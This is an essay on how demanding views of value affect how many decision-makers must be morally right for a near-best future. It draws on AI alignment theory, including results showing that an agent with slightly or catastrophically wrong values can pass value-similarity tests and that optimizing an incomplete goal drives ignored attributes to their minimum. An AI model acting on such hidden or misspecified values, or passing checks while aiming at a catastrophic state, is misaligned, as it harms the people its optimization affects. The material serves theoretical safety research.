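# Whether demanding views of value require nearly everyone to be morally right

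## What it means for a view of value to be fussy, and for enough people to be right

Axiology is the part of ethics that ranks outcomes as better or worse. Some philosophers now use it to ask how good the long-run future of civilization would be if humanity survives. One answer is that a world of broadly decent people, with plenty for everyone and no great cruelty, would be close to as good as things can get. Another is that such a world could fall far short of the best possible future, because decent people still get important moral questions wrong and one serious mistake could lose most of the value that was possible. Someone who accepts the second answer needs a further argument to conclude that nearly everyone has to be morally right for the future to go really well.

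The contrast between the two answers comes from *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse developed the contrast in "No Easy Eutopia". They then asked, in Forethought's "Convergence and Compromise" (2025), who would have to aim at the good and how successfully.

A resource holder is any person, group or institution that decides how some share of civilization's resources is used. If a hundred resource holders divide everything civilization can use into equal shares, and ninety-nine of them act on correct values, how much value is lost because the other one doesn't?

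If the value of the whole is the sum of what the shares yield, and the one person in a hundred who doesn't act on correct values merely wastes her share, then at most one per cent of the value is lost. The loss could be far greater if she uses her share to make something terrible or to wreck what the other ninety-nine are building. Or there might be no loss, if a future is already about as good as it can be once half the shares are used well. The description of the case doesn't settle which of these is true. It also relies on the phrase "act on correct values", which covers a lot.

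### Scoring a future

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) provides a scale for measuring how much value a mistake loses. A future with no value, such as one in which all Earth-originating life dies out, scores 0, and the best feasible future scores 1. "Best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of your probability distribution over how valuable the future will be, so you give only a one in ten thousand chance to anything better. The top of the scale depends on your beliefs about what is possible. If you learn that a galaxy's worth of matter can support far more value than you had supposed, every ordinary future scores lower, even though nothing about those futures has changed. Futures with more bad in them than good score below 0.

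A future is *mostly-great* if it has more than half the value of the best feasible one, and *near-best* if it has at least nine tenths. These cut-offs are stipulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse write mainly of mostly-great futures in their essay, while MacAskill's short summary of it, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, mostly uses "near-best". The distinction matters here because the same share of mistaken people may well leave a future mostly-great but not near-best.

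For anyone who ranks gambles by expected value, a future at 0.5 is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A future at 0.9 is as good as a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of extinction and the best feasible future otherwise. Falling short of the best feasible future can therefore be as serious a loss as a very large risk of extinction.

Moorhouse argued in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a low-scoring future need not be bleak. He said that our own world with all the pain removed might reach only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value, and so might a future wildly better than today's, but the joy and freedom in such a world would be entirely real. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5 to 10 per cent, up from below 1 per cent in his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*.

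### Fussy and easygoing, linear and bounded

A view of value is *fussy* if, on that view, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best feasible one, and *easygoing* if a wide range of decent futures does. Both terms describe how a view ranks outcomes, not how strict it is about personal conduct. A morality that asks for heroic sacrifice could still be easygoing if many different futures contain what the sacrifice is meant to achieve.

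Hedonistic utilitarianism looks simple but is a good example of a fussy view. It holds that value is the total of pleasure minus pain. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that two people who accept this still need to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. A footnote in *Convergence and Compromise* adds that value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution: a few possible experiences far outstrip the rest, and the vast majority deliver less than half of what the best ones do. If so, a civilization could fill galaxies with happy lives of the wrong kind and fail to be even mostly-great. This conclusion depends heavily on the fat tail, which is a guess about the space of possible experiences and not part of utilitarianism itself. A hedonist who thinks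 that most pleasures deliver about the same value per unit of resources has a much less fussy view.

Someone with an easygoing view might think things are about as good as they can get provided she and the people close to her live good lives and the rest of the future isn't abject. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a view like this and say it presents a wide target; many kinds of future would satisfy it without anyone trying to.

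A second distinction concerns how value responds to resources. A view is *linear in resources* if twice the resources, used equally well, yield twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the usual example, since two galaxies full of happy people count for twice as much as one. But linear preferences needn't be altruistic. Someone who wants to collect galaxies, and wants each new one as much as the last, has them too. A view is *bounded* if value cannot rise above some ceiling, however many resources are used. For example, your view is bounded if your ideal is a thriving common-sense utopia across the Milky Way and what happens in other galaxies adds nothing. Many views are neither linear nor bounded, such as one on which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value.

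Linear views of value tend to be fussy and bounded views tend to be easygoing, but there are exceptions in both directions. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* comes close to equating the two distinctions when it calls powerholders whose preferences have diminishing returns "easygoers". Suppose value is simply the number of people living decent lives, of whatever sort. This view is linear but easygoing, because any decent civilization that spread widely enough would score close to 1. A bounded view can be very fussy if it puts a ceiling on goods but counts bads separately, so that no amount of good can offset them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that on such a view, a large civilization would easily reach the ceiling on goods but could still have zero or negative net value if even a small part of its resources went into making bad things.

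### What being right involves

The ninety-nine in the opening case had correct beliefs about what makes a future good, wanted to act on those beliefs, and had the means to do so.

The belief part is demanding if the correct view is fussy. *The case for trying to make good futures better* puts this more bluntly than *The Basic Case*'s companion pieces, making a near-best future depend on the right answer to every important moral question. There are many such questions, including whether adding happy people makes the world better and what we owe to digital minds designed never to complain. In Forethought's piece on moral diversity, a person instead needs the right starting intuitions, the right way of reflecting on them, and a strong commitment to spend most of her resources on whatever she concludes. The piece's rough guesses are that 0.1 to 50 per cent of people have the commitment, that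 10 to 50 per cent of those reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of those start from the right intuitions. Multiplied together, these give anything from one person in four to one in a million. That range is too wide to plan on, and nearly all of the width comes from commitment and starting intuitions (factors of 500 and 100), with reflection adding only a factor of 5.

People aren't always motivated to act on their moral beliefs, though how far belief and motivation can diverge is an old dispute. Internalists think that a moral judgment necessarily motivates the person who makes it, while externalists, as Zhang (2021) explains, think that the connection is only contingent. The entry on moral motivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006) starts from a fact that both camps have to explain, which is that our moral judgments typically move us to some degree, but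 we don't always do what we think we ought to. Neither position is very reassuring for MacAskill and Moorhouse. If internalism is true, people may avoid learning things that would commit them to act, much as they avoid a lecture about giving to charity. If externalism is true, they can accept the whole argument without changing what they do.

Wealth does not seem to close the gap either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which at a 5 per cent return brings in $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since billionaires reinvest most of their income, and their giving may be more like 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend.

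People with the right values and strong motivation to act on them also need power. They achieve little if an earlier generation has already locked in the important decisions, or if competition between groups drives events and nobody is really choosing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence*, or WAM-convergence, for the case in which most people with power come to understand correctly what makes the future good and are significantly motivated by it. They ask whether this would happen under "reasonably good conditions", with no extinction, no early lock-in and nothing else in the way, and they assume that a mostly-great future would follow if it did. They judge it unlikely. They are more hopeful about a partial version, in which only a minority converges (weighted by power, and no smaller than about one in a million, or some 8,000 people today)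 and has to bargain for the rest of what it wants. They do not specify whether "most" means 51 per cent or 99. The essay is about how *likely* convergence is, so they did not need to work out how much of it would be enough.

People can also want the good in two different ways. In the paper's example, Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. If she would keep doing it after learning that something else was better, she wants the good *de re*, meaning she wants a particular thing that may happen to be good. If she would switch, she wants the good *de dicto*, meaning she wants whatever turns out to be good. Wanting the good *de dicto* gives her a reason to look for her own mistakes, whereas if she wants it *de re*, she is right only if she started out right.

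If the correct view is easygoing, the first Alice is probably good enough. If it is fussy, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for people to hit such a narrow target without anyone aiming at it, unless something else steered them there, as natural selection steered animals towards flight. But many moral philosophers dislike *de dicto* motivation, the desire to do what is right as such. They call it a fetish because they think a good person cares about her friends, or about the suffering in front of her, and not about rightness itself. Michael Smith built a well-known argument on this charge in 1994, and Zhang extends it to people whom the *de dicto* desire moves only in part. The charge concerns what makes a person admirable, however, and even if it is fair, a civilization might still need many people with this desire to find a narrow target.

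Talk of correct values doesn't have to presuppose moral realism, the position that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. An anti-realist can read "correct" as "what I would endorse on reflection", which is how *The value of moral diversity* defines it. (Reading it as "what I prefer now" would make convergence almost hopeless, since some of my preferences are about me in particular, such as that I not starve.) The question is then how many other resource holders must, after their own reflection, end up with values close to those I would reach after mine. Its structure is the same as under realism, but agreement is less likely. There are no moral facts to draw people together, and much depends on choices that reflection leaves open, such as how much weight to give first intuitions against simplicity, or how far you are willing to drift from the person you are now. Some commenters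 on the essay replied that they expect, on reflection, to want other people to get what those people themselves want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a six-year-old's certainty that he and his classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison is good, but it won't worry anyone for whom respect for other people's wishes is among the last things they would give up.

### How right, and how many

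*Convergence and Compromise* compares the search for a mostly-great future to a voyage to an uninhabited island. The crew are more likely to get there if the island is large and close, if they navigate well, and if the ship can send out small boats, so that the expedition succeeds without everyone on board having to land. A fussy view makes the island small, so the navigation has to be good, but this does not by itself determine how many of the crew must go ashore.

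So a view can make two separate demands, one on how accurate a decision-maker has to be and one on how many decision-makers have to be that accurate. Invented numbers for the hundred equal holders show the difference, assuming that value simply adds up across their shares. If all hundred accept the same slightly mistaken theory of welfare, and each gets 0.3 of what her share could have yielded, the total is 0.3 of what was possible, despite their perfect agreement. If sixty of them are exactly right and forty produce nothing of value, the total is 0.6, which makes the future mostly-great even though two fifths of the holders are in error. Fussiness explains why a slightly wrong theory yields 0.3 and not 0.95, but not how the value achieved in each part of civilization combines into the value of the whole. That depends on the *aggregation rule*, and addition is only one candidate.

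"How many" is also ambiguous, though the equal shares hid this. Suppose the ninety-nine people who are right control a tenth of the resources, and the one who is wrong, and who produces nothing of value, controls the rest. Under the same adding-up rule, the future scores at most 0.1, even though 99 per cent of people are right. At the other extreme, MacAskill was surprised by how many people think that even a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of a near-best future, because the ruler would work out what was good and come to want it. If they are correct, one person being right is enough, but only because that person controls everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore weight people by their power. Forethought's model of moral diversity counts powerholders one by one, which works because it assumes that rival groups have equal resources per member on average. That is a large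 assumption, because the same piece expects automation to shift wealth towards the owners of capital, which is already spread far more unequally than labour.

The number of people on each side matters again wherever people vote. Under majority rule, fifty-one people out of a hundred can forbid what the other forty-nine would have built, even if the fifty-one hold only a tenth of the wealth.

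## How accurate a single decision-maker must be

Suppose one person controls all of civilization's resources. She is sincere and competent, her moral views are nearly right, and she will spend everything on whatever she thinks is best. It then no longer matters how many people are right, and any loss of value comes from her moral errors. How accurate must her views be?

Much of the work on this question comes from AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people want them to have. A very capable machine with slightly wrong goals poses much the same problem as a very powerful person with slightly wrong values, and the same mathematics applies to both.

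### When mistakes multiply

In "No Easy Eutopia", MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which the value of the future, V, is the product of K factors, each between zero and one: V = v1 × v2 × … × vK. One factor might be how well the ruler understands which beings matter morally, and another how well she understands what makes a life go well.

If the value of the future is the product of several factors, a single decision-maker must be very accurate on each one. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten factors. If she scores 0.9 on every one, the future scores about 0.35, which is not even mostly-great. If she scores 0.99 on each, the future scores 0.90, which is only just near-best. She needs 0.933 on each to get half of the best feasible value.

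Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the ruler's logarithmic shortfalls on the factors add up. Their total can be at most about 0.69 if she wants half the value, and about 0.105 if she wants a near-best future, with nine tenths of the value. For a near-best future, she can fall short by roughly 1 per cent on each of ten factors, or 0.1 per cent on each of a hundred. The shortfalls can also be uneven, so nine perfect scores and one score of 0.5 still give her half the value. But a zero on any factor gives her no value, whatever her other scores.

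A decision-maker is very unlikely to get a good score by luck. Suppose there are only five factors, and her score on each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The chance that the product of her scores exceeds one half is 1 − ½(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L is the natural logarithm of 2. This is about 0.00075, or one in 1,300. The chance of a near-best future is about one in ten million.

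This result depends heavily on the assumption that the five scores are independent. Someone who thinks carefully about which beings matter probably also thinks carefully about what is good for them, so her scores should rise and fall together. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, the chance of exceeding one half is 13 per cent, more than 170 times the chance under independence. The true chance is presumably between these two figures, but nobody has a good estimate of where.

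A product is the right form when every factor is essential, meaning that the future is worth nothing without it. Consciousness is a plausible example, since many people think a universe of intelligent machines with no experiences would be worth nothing. A sum is the right form when each good is worth having by itself. If value is the sum of ten equally important goods, scoring 0.9 on each gives a total of 0.9, and so does fully achieving nine and missing the tenth entirely. You can often tell which form fits by asking whether improving one thing matters more when everything else is going well, as it does in a product but not in a sum.

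Value can also be a product of several factors because the factors are rates. On a total hedonist view, the value of the future is the amount of matter people put to use, times the share of it that goes into minds, times the amount of experience each unit of mind supports, times how good that experience is. Multiplying these factors doesn't require the claim that they are four essential ingredients of the good life.

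Most people's views of value are probably partly multiplicative and partly additive. A world could still be very good without music, but not without anyone in it. This suggests that the values of a few essential things are multiplied together, and that the value of each is the sum of many smaller things. If so, the relevant K is the number of essential things, which could be far smaller than the number of open moral questions.

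The model also can't score any future below zero, because it multiplies numbers between zero and one. A ruler who fills the galaxies with suffering therefore scores no worse than one who leaves them empty. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because two negative factors multiply to a positive one, so a future with two moral disasters would count as good. The model needs a separate term for the bad a ruler causes, since the product measures only how much good she misses.

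### Is value fragile?

*Value fragility* is the claim that strongly optimizing for slightly wrong values leads to an outcome that is poor by the right values. In the best-known version, *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail.

He supported this by removing one value at a time. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay a single highly optimized experience forever. A mind that wants to feel it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has, ends up in an experience machine of its own making. And a mind that wants real discoveries but sees no value in anyone's experiencing them might fill the universe with achievements that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky thought that more than one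 human value is essential in this way, but not that all of them are. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as his top three, and added that if aliens had evolved just those few things, we might even want to be friends with them. This is fairly hopeful, because it suggests that a few essential values account for most of what matters.

Yudkowsky argues that even a highly intelligent mind need not find endless repetition pointless, because the human taste for novelty is a quirk that evolution happened to give us. An efficient maximizer of almost anything else would explore for as long as exploring helped, and then repeat the best option it had found.

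Not everyone agrees that Yudkowsky's imagined futures are worthless, though. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, mentions that various friends accept repeated bliss, or life in an experience machine, as perfectly good. A ruler who leaves boredom out of his values loses nothing if they are right. But if Yudkowsky is right, then once somebody optimizes hard for either his values or theirs, the two are about as far apart as his are from those of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

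Katja Grace raised a different objection, which Carlsmith takes up. Yudkowsky's examples each leave out a whole value, which is a very particular way of being slightly wrong. A translation can be imperfect because it skips a chapter or because its word choices are a bit off, and you could still enjoy the second kind. A ruler who has grown up among people and thought about ethics is unlikely to forget consciousness altogether. She is more likely to care about it a little too much or too little, or to draw its boundary in the wrong place. Yudkowsky does make the broader claim elsewhere, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. He imagines an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and says that the value of the result falls off rapidly as you mutate it. But this image isn't an argument, and it leaves open how rapidly the value falls and why.

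The closest thing to an argument that Carlsmith has seen is called *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Slightly wrong values may agree closely with correct values about the options people normally consider, but strong optimization searches a far larger range, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, you can't infer how good a future really is from the fact that it is the best possible one by the wrong values, and you should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith says that this argument is not airtight, and that someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

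Fragility is a kind of sensitivity, so whether value is fragile depends on which errors you have in mind and what happens after someone makes them. A ruler who acts once and can never revise a mistake is in a much worse position than one who makes the same mistake but can notice it later.

Value isn't fragile at all to errors that are small for every possible future. Suppose the ruler's estimate of each future's value is off by at most e, and she picks the future she rates highest. Its true value is at least her estimate minus e. That estimate is at least as high as her estimate of the truly best future, which she has underrated by at most e. So the future she picks is at most 2e worse than the best one. If all her estimates are within 0.05 of the truth, she gets a near-best future no matter how hard she optimizes, and if they are all off by less than 0.25, she gets a mostly-great one.

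But she has to be this accurate about *all* possible futures, including ones nobody has ever thought about. If she judges ordinary futures well but strange ones badly, she will overrate some strange ones and underrate others. When she picks the future she rates highest, she is quite likely to pick one of those she has overrated.

People often confuse fragility with the worry that people who reflect carefully on their values will end up disagreeing. Either could be true without the other. A ruler who starts out wrong might be bound to arrive at exactly the right values if she thinks for long enough, in which case fragility would do no harm. Or people might disagree forever, but only about things that matter very little to each of them. Most of the value is lost only if value is fragile and the disagreement lasts. Carlsmith thinks it would be very convenient if human values converged on reflection,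 and that so far nobody has defended the claim.

Carlsmith also points out that extremal Goodhart, as usually stated, sets no minimum on how much two sets of values must differ for it to apply. If it rules out a machine with slightly inhuman values, it also seems to rule out most other people, and perhaps you after reading a book that changed you a bit. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many human rulers would produce a far better future than one full of paperclips. Without such a minimum, the argument proves too much, and how much value is lost under a ruler has to depend on what kind of mistake she makes.

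### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the kind of mistake in Yudkowsky's examples. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. As long as an unmentioned attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the goal mentions.

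This may not be a disaster, but their main theorem gives conditions under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. Roughly, any change to the world, taken far enough, must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. In their example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. When they tell the system to maximize only the first two, overall value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair.

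In that example, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the designers' best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises only two of them produces about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. That is 71 per cent of the best possible value, which counts as mostly-great in the terms used for futures. Omitting attributes leads to the theorem's unlimited disasters only if those attributes can fall a very long way.

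Neth makes a similar criticism in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). He thinks the model is worth studying but that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell picked the wrong condition. It is too weak because it can hold even when optimizing for the wrong thing makes the world better than it was. It is also too strong because it excludes every view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and leaving things out can do harm on those views too.

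His own example has two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Value is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and resources are limited so that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A ruler who cares only about happiness produces about 4.25 of it and no beauty. This is a slight improvement if the world started with 2 of each, since value rises from 4 to 4.25, but a large loss if it started with 3 of each, since value falls from 6 to 4.25.

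Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible world contains more than the minimum of at least one thing the ruler ignores, which means she can't reach the best. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if the present world contains more than the minimum of some ignored thing, and any world with only the minimum of that thing would be worse than the present one. Her optimizing then eventually leaves everyone worse off than if she had done nothing. Neth also separates loss measured against the best possible world from loss measured against the present world. For the ruler who starts with 2 of each, the first loss is about 2.4 and the second is slightly below zero, which is a small gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned with the first kind of loss, which could be enormous even if the ruler made life much better for everyone alive.

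Neth notes that a simplified goal could also be wrong by including all the right things with the wrong weights, which is closer to the mistakes Grace had in mind. His two goods can show how much this matters. Suppose the correct view gives happiness and beauty equal weight, and the ruler gives happiness too much. The scores below are fractions of the best possible value, first if the two goods add and then if they multiply.

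| Ruler's weight on happiness, relative to beauty | Score if value is x + y | Score if value is x × y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| ignores beauty | 0.64 | 0 |

A ruler who cares twice as much about happiness as she should still gets a near-best world on either view. Even if she cares five times as much as she should, the world is mostly-great. Grace's objection looks strong here, since a ruler who weighs things somewhat wrongly loses little value, while one who leaves something out entirely can lose all of it.

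But much of this tolerance depends on each further unit of a good requiring more resources than the last. In Neth's example, each further unit of happiness takes twice the resources of the one before, so even a ruler biased toward happiness soon prefers to put resources into beauty. If every unit of either good took the same resources, a ruler with the slightest preference for happiness would produce nothing else. This would lose no value if the goods add with equal weight, but all of it if they multiply. Views that are linear in resources lack this protection against bias.

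A ruler could also start out wrong and correct herself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a person can keep replacing a robot's goal as circumstances change, and the robot leaves the attributes the goal doesn't mention unchanged in the meantime, the process ends at the best possible state. Neth replies that the person would have to be able to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and that people use simplified goals because they can't do that. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things start getting worse and looking for a better goal. The rule works for a person supervising a robot because the person's own values are the correct ones. A ruler with slightly wrong values has no such supervisor. Judged by her own values, everything is going well, so she would need something other than those values to discover that it isn't.

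### Being right almost everywhere

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must pass a test before it gets any power. Researchers train the agent until its values are similar enough to human values by some fixed standard, then let it optimize the world with ever greater force. Its values count as *catastrophic* if expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as its power grows, however it optimizes and whatever state the world starts in. The researchers want a test strict enough to rule this out, and Cross and colleagues study three such tests.

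In the first, there are finitely many possible states of the world, and both people and the agent rate each one from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). The agent passes if it disagrees with people about no more than a given fraction of the states. The paper's example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches, giving four possible states. People rate both trains going straight at 0.9. They give 0.7 and 0.4 to the two states in which one train makes a needless turn, and 0 to the state in which both turn and crash. Suppose an agent agrees about the first three states but rates the crash at 1. It disagrees about only one state in four, so it passes any test that allows disagreement about a quarter of them, but it will crash the trains because it rates that state highest.

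More generally, if people rate no state at exactly 1 and don't rate all states the same, catastrophic values can pass whenever the test allows even one disagreement. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent is too high because it allows one disagreement.

People who rate some states as perfect can tolerate more error. Provided they use at least three different ratings, catastrophic values can pass the test only if it allows disagreement about every perfect state plus one more. An agent that still gives full marks to some perfect state might well aim for it, so a reliably catastrophic agent has to be wrong about all of them and also overrate something terrible. With a thousand states, one mistake is enough if none are perfect, but it takes 301 if 300 are perfect. Cross and colleagues explain this by saying that people who value many states highly are less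 picky about where they end up.

This result suggests that easygoing views leave room for error and demanding ones don't, but the protection is narrow. Only a state rated exactly 1 counts as perfect, so a world with hundreds of states at 0.99 gets no protection. In the railway junction example, if people rate both trains going straight at 1 instead of 0.9, catastrophic values require two mistakes instead of one, although nothing about the trains has changed. The definition of catastrophic is also very strict, because it requires the agent to do badly however it optimizes. An agent that rates both the perfect state and the crash at 1 might choose either, so it doesn't count as catastrophic.

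The second test is for a continuous world, such as one that consists of the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The agent passes if it rarely disagrees with people by more than some small tolerance. However small the tolerance, and however rare the larger disagreements must be, some catastrophic values pass. Cross and colleagues construct them by starting from human values and adding a spike at the worst possible state, so that the agent rates that state as the best. The spike is so thin that the test almost never detects it.

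This holds for every continuous view that uses the whole scale from 0 to 1, even one on which 99 per cent of all states are perfect. The agent can rate every perfect state too low by less than the tolerance, which leaves the spike as the only peak. A large share of perfect states therefore helps only if the test requires exact agreement. The ruler whose estimates were all within 0.05 of the truth was guaranteed a near-best future, but if even one in a billion of her estimates can be further off, she has no guarantee of how good the future will be.

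The third test builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model but rules out the mistake they studied. The agent must care about every attribute that people care about and always want more of each, so only its trade-offs between them can be wrong. Such an agent ends up somewhere on the frontier where you can't get more of one good thing without giving up some of another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible states is bounded, the agent can do as badly as the worst point on that frontier but no worse. In their example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it buys the cheapest ingredients and serves as many meals as it can, but no customer is satisfied.

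This is probably the most useful of the three results for the ruler, because it shows her what to look at. If every efficient way of using the world's resources would be mostly-great, she only has to care about the right things, in any proportions. In Neth's example where the goods are added, the worst efficient world scores 0.64, so any ruler who cares about both goods would choose a mostly-great world. If the goods are multiplied, the worst efficient world scores zero, and her proportions matter a great deal.

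These theorems all prove that some bad values would pass the test, but not how likely anyone is to end up with them, as Cross and colleagues make clear. They don't consider the thin spike particularly natural, and they expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to suit people well. To calculate a probability, you would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. They consider assuming that simpler values are more likely, but simplicity depends on the language you use to describe the values, so the assumption doesn't settle much without further ones.

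It is hard to imagine a ruler whose values are ordinary and decent except that she considers the worst possible world the best, but human moral theories do go wrong in a related way. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of town and then run to opposite ends of the map. The theories all imply that you should give to the poor and not steal. Taken to extremes, one implies tiling the universe with rats on heroin and another implies singing hymns forever in enormous cubes of semiprecious stone. If theories agree about everyday cases and disagree at the extremes, a ruler can pass every test we'd think of setting and still be badly wrong about the extreme futures she has the power to create.

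Perhaps a ruler shouldn't optimize so hard. Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, agents that choose from some top fraction of their options and don't insist on the very best. This protects her against disaster by making it less likely that a single hidden error decides everything. But if the correct view is fussy, it also means giving up on a near-best outcome. When a few possible experiences are far better than all the others, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, a typical option from the top 1 per cent may have much less than half the value of the best one.

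### Free parameters

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a ruler who makes no identifiable mistake could miss most of the value, because ethics contains many *free parameters*, questions that neither logic nor evidence seems to settle. Two classical utilitarians, for example, can still disagree about which experiences are best and what produces them most efficiently. According to Forethought's essay, if moral realism is false, nothing in the experiences themselves determines which are best. Shared human preferences don't help much either, since we didn't evolve preferences about states of mind that no human has experienced. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare agreement on such questions to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

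Anyone who isn't a utilitarian has more questions to settle. They must decide which theory of welfare is correct, and in which exact version. They must also decide whether anything besides welfare matters, how much it matters, and, if a good has diminishing returns, what shape the curve takes. Carlsmith makes the same point on a smaller scale when he imagines utilitarians splitting into factions that favour "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2", slightly different ways of arranging matter to produce perfect bliss. Each faction regards the other's ideal as a waste of matter.

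According to Forethought, we don't notice such disagreements now because most of what people currently agree on is useful for almost any purpose. If you think a good life is a pleasant one, and I think it is one in which people get what they want, we'll both vote for hospitals. Once everyone is healthy and rich and technology can produce very specific kinds of life, we'll want different things. Your ideal life might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which I would value little because there would be so few desires to satisfy.

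This shows that two well-informed rulers could want different futures. It shows much less about how bad each future would be by the other ruler's standards, which determines how accurate a ruler must be. If each faction thinks the other's kind of hedonium is 95 per cent as good as its own, both get a near-best future whichever one rules. If each thinks the other's kind is worth only 2 per cent as much, the losing faction misses out on almost all the value it could have had. The argument works only in the second kind of case, so it too relies on the fat-tail guess. Without that guess, rulers could disagree about many free parameters and still lose little value by each other's standards.

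Some of the parameters on the list aren't really free, either. A ruler who is wrong about which physical structures produce a given experience most efficiently can find out by experiment, because that is an engineering question. Only the questions about value lack this check, so the product model has fewer factors on which she can go wrong without ever noticing.

A ruler who is unsure what is most valuable might hedge by dividing her resources among the candidates. If value is linear in resources and only one of ten recipes for bliss is worth anything, dividing them equally guarantees her a tenth of the best feasible value. Betting everything on one recipe gives her a one-in-ten chance of all of it. The expected value is the same, but only the bet can produce a mostly-great future. If value is instead bounded, and a tenth of the resources is enough to come close to the upper bound, hedging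 solves her problem.

### Would many slightly wrong rulers do better than one?

Carlsmith worries about a single agent that settles its values and then rearranges everything within reach to suit them. We have never faced quite that situation. Many people feel that the danger would fade if power stayed divided, even if nobody in power had exactly the right values, but it's surprisingly hard to explain why.

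Replacing one ruler with many may not help if all of them have slightly wrong values. A larger group may be more likely to include someone with the right values, but then not everyone in it is wrong, which is the case in question. Rivals may also keep each other from going to extremes, although a ruler with a hundredth of the galaxies could still do something extreme with them. If the rulers bargain their way to a joint plan, they may end up acting like one agent with blended values, and there's no particular reason why a blend of wrong values should be right. If they instead divide the universe and each optimizes their own part, one region could fill up with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks, and someone who cares about none of these gains nothing from the variety.

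The best hope may be that people who have to live alongside each other create something none of them planned, as scientists or neighbours sometimes do. Nobody has explained how this would work for a civilization that can make nearly anything it wants, or why the result should be good by the standards of someone who isn't there.

The product model at least gives a definite answer when the rulers do not interact. If the five factors again have random, independent scores, and value adds up across equal shares, a single ruler scores about 0.03 on average but has a one-in-1,300 chance of a mostly-great future. A thousand rulers who make independent mistakes have the same expected average, but their good and bad luck cancels out, so their combined score will almost certainly be very close to 0.03 and has practically no chance of reaching one half.

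## How the number who must be right depends on how value adds up

If a thousand rulers each score about 0.03, their average is also about 0.03, which is too low for a great future. The total rises if some of them are exactly right. The number needed for a great future depends on the aggregation rule.

### When value simply adds

Let s be the share of civilization's resources whose holders use them as well as possible. The other holders are decent but mistaken, and they achieve only the residual value ε, a fraction of what their resources could have yielded. If value adds up across shares, the future scores

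V = s + (1 − s)ε

and reaching a target T takes a share of at least

s = (T − ε) / (1 − ε).

Suppose the correct view is so fussy that a decent but mistaken holder of resources achieves only 1 per cent of the value she could have. A mostly-great future then requires about 49.5 per cent of resources to be held by people who accept that view, and a near-best one requires 89.9 per cent. The table gives the shares required when mistaken holders achieve other percentages.

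| Residual value (ε) | Share needed for a score of 0.5 | Share needed for a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 49.5% | 89.9% |
| 0.3 | 28.6% | 85.7% |
| 0.6 | none | 75% |
| 0.95 | none | none |

When value adds up across resources, the share that must be held by people who are morally right never exceeds the target, however fussy the view is. Even if mistaken holders waste everything, people who are right and hold half the resources still produce half the value. A fussy view of this kind therefore requires people who are right to hold a majority of resources, or a large supermajority, but it requires them to hold nearly all only if the target is close to 1. A target of 0.99, for example, requires 99 per cent of resources.

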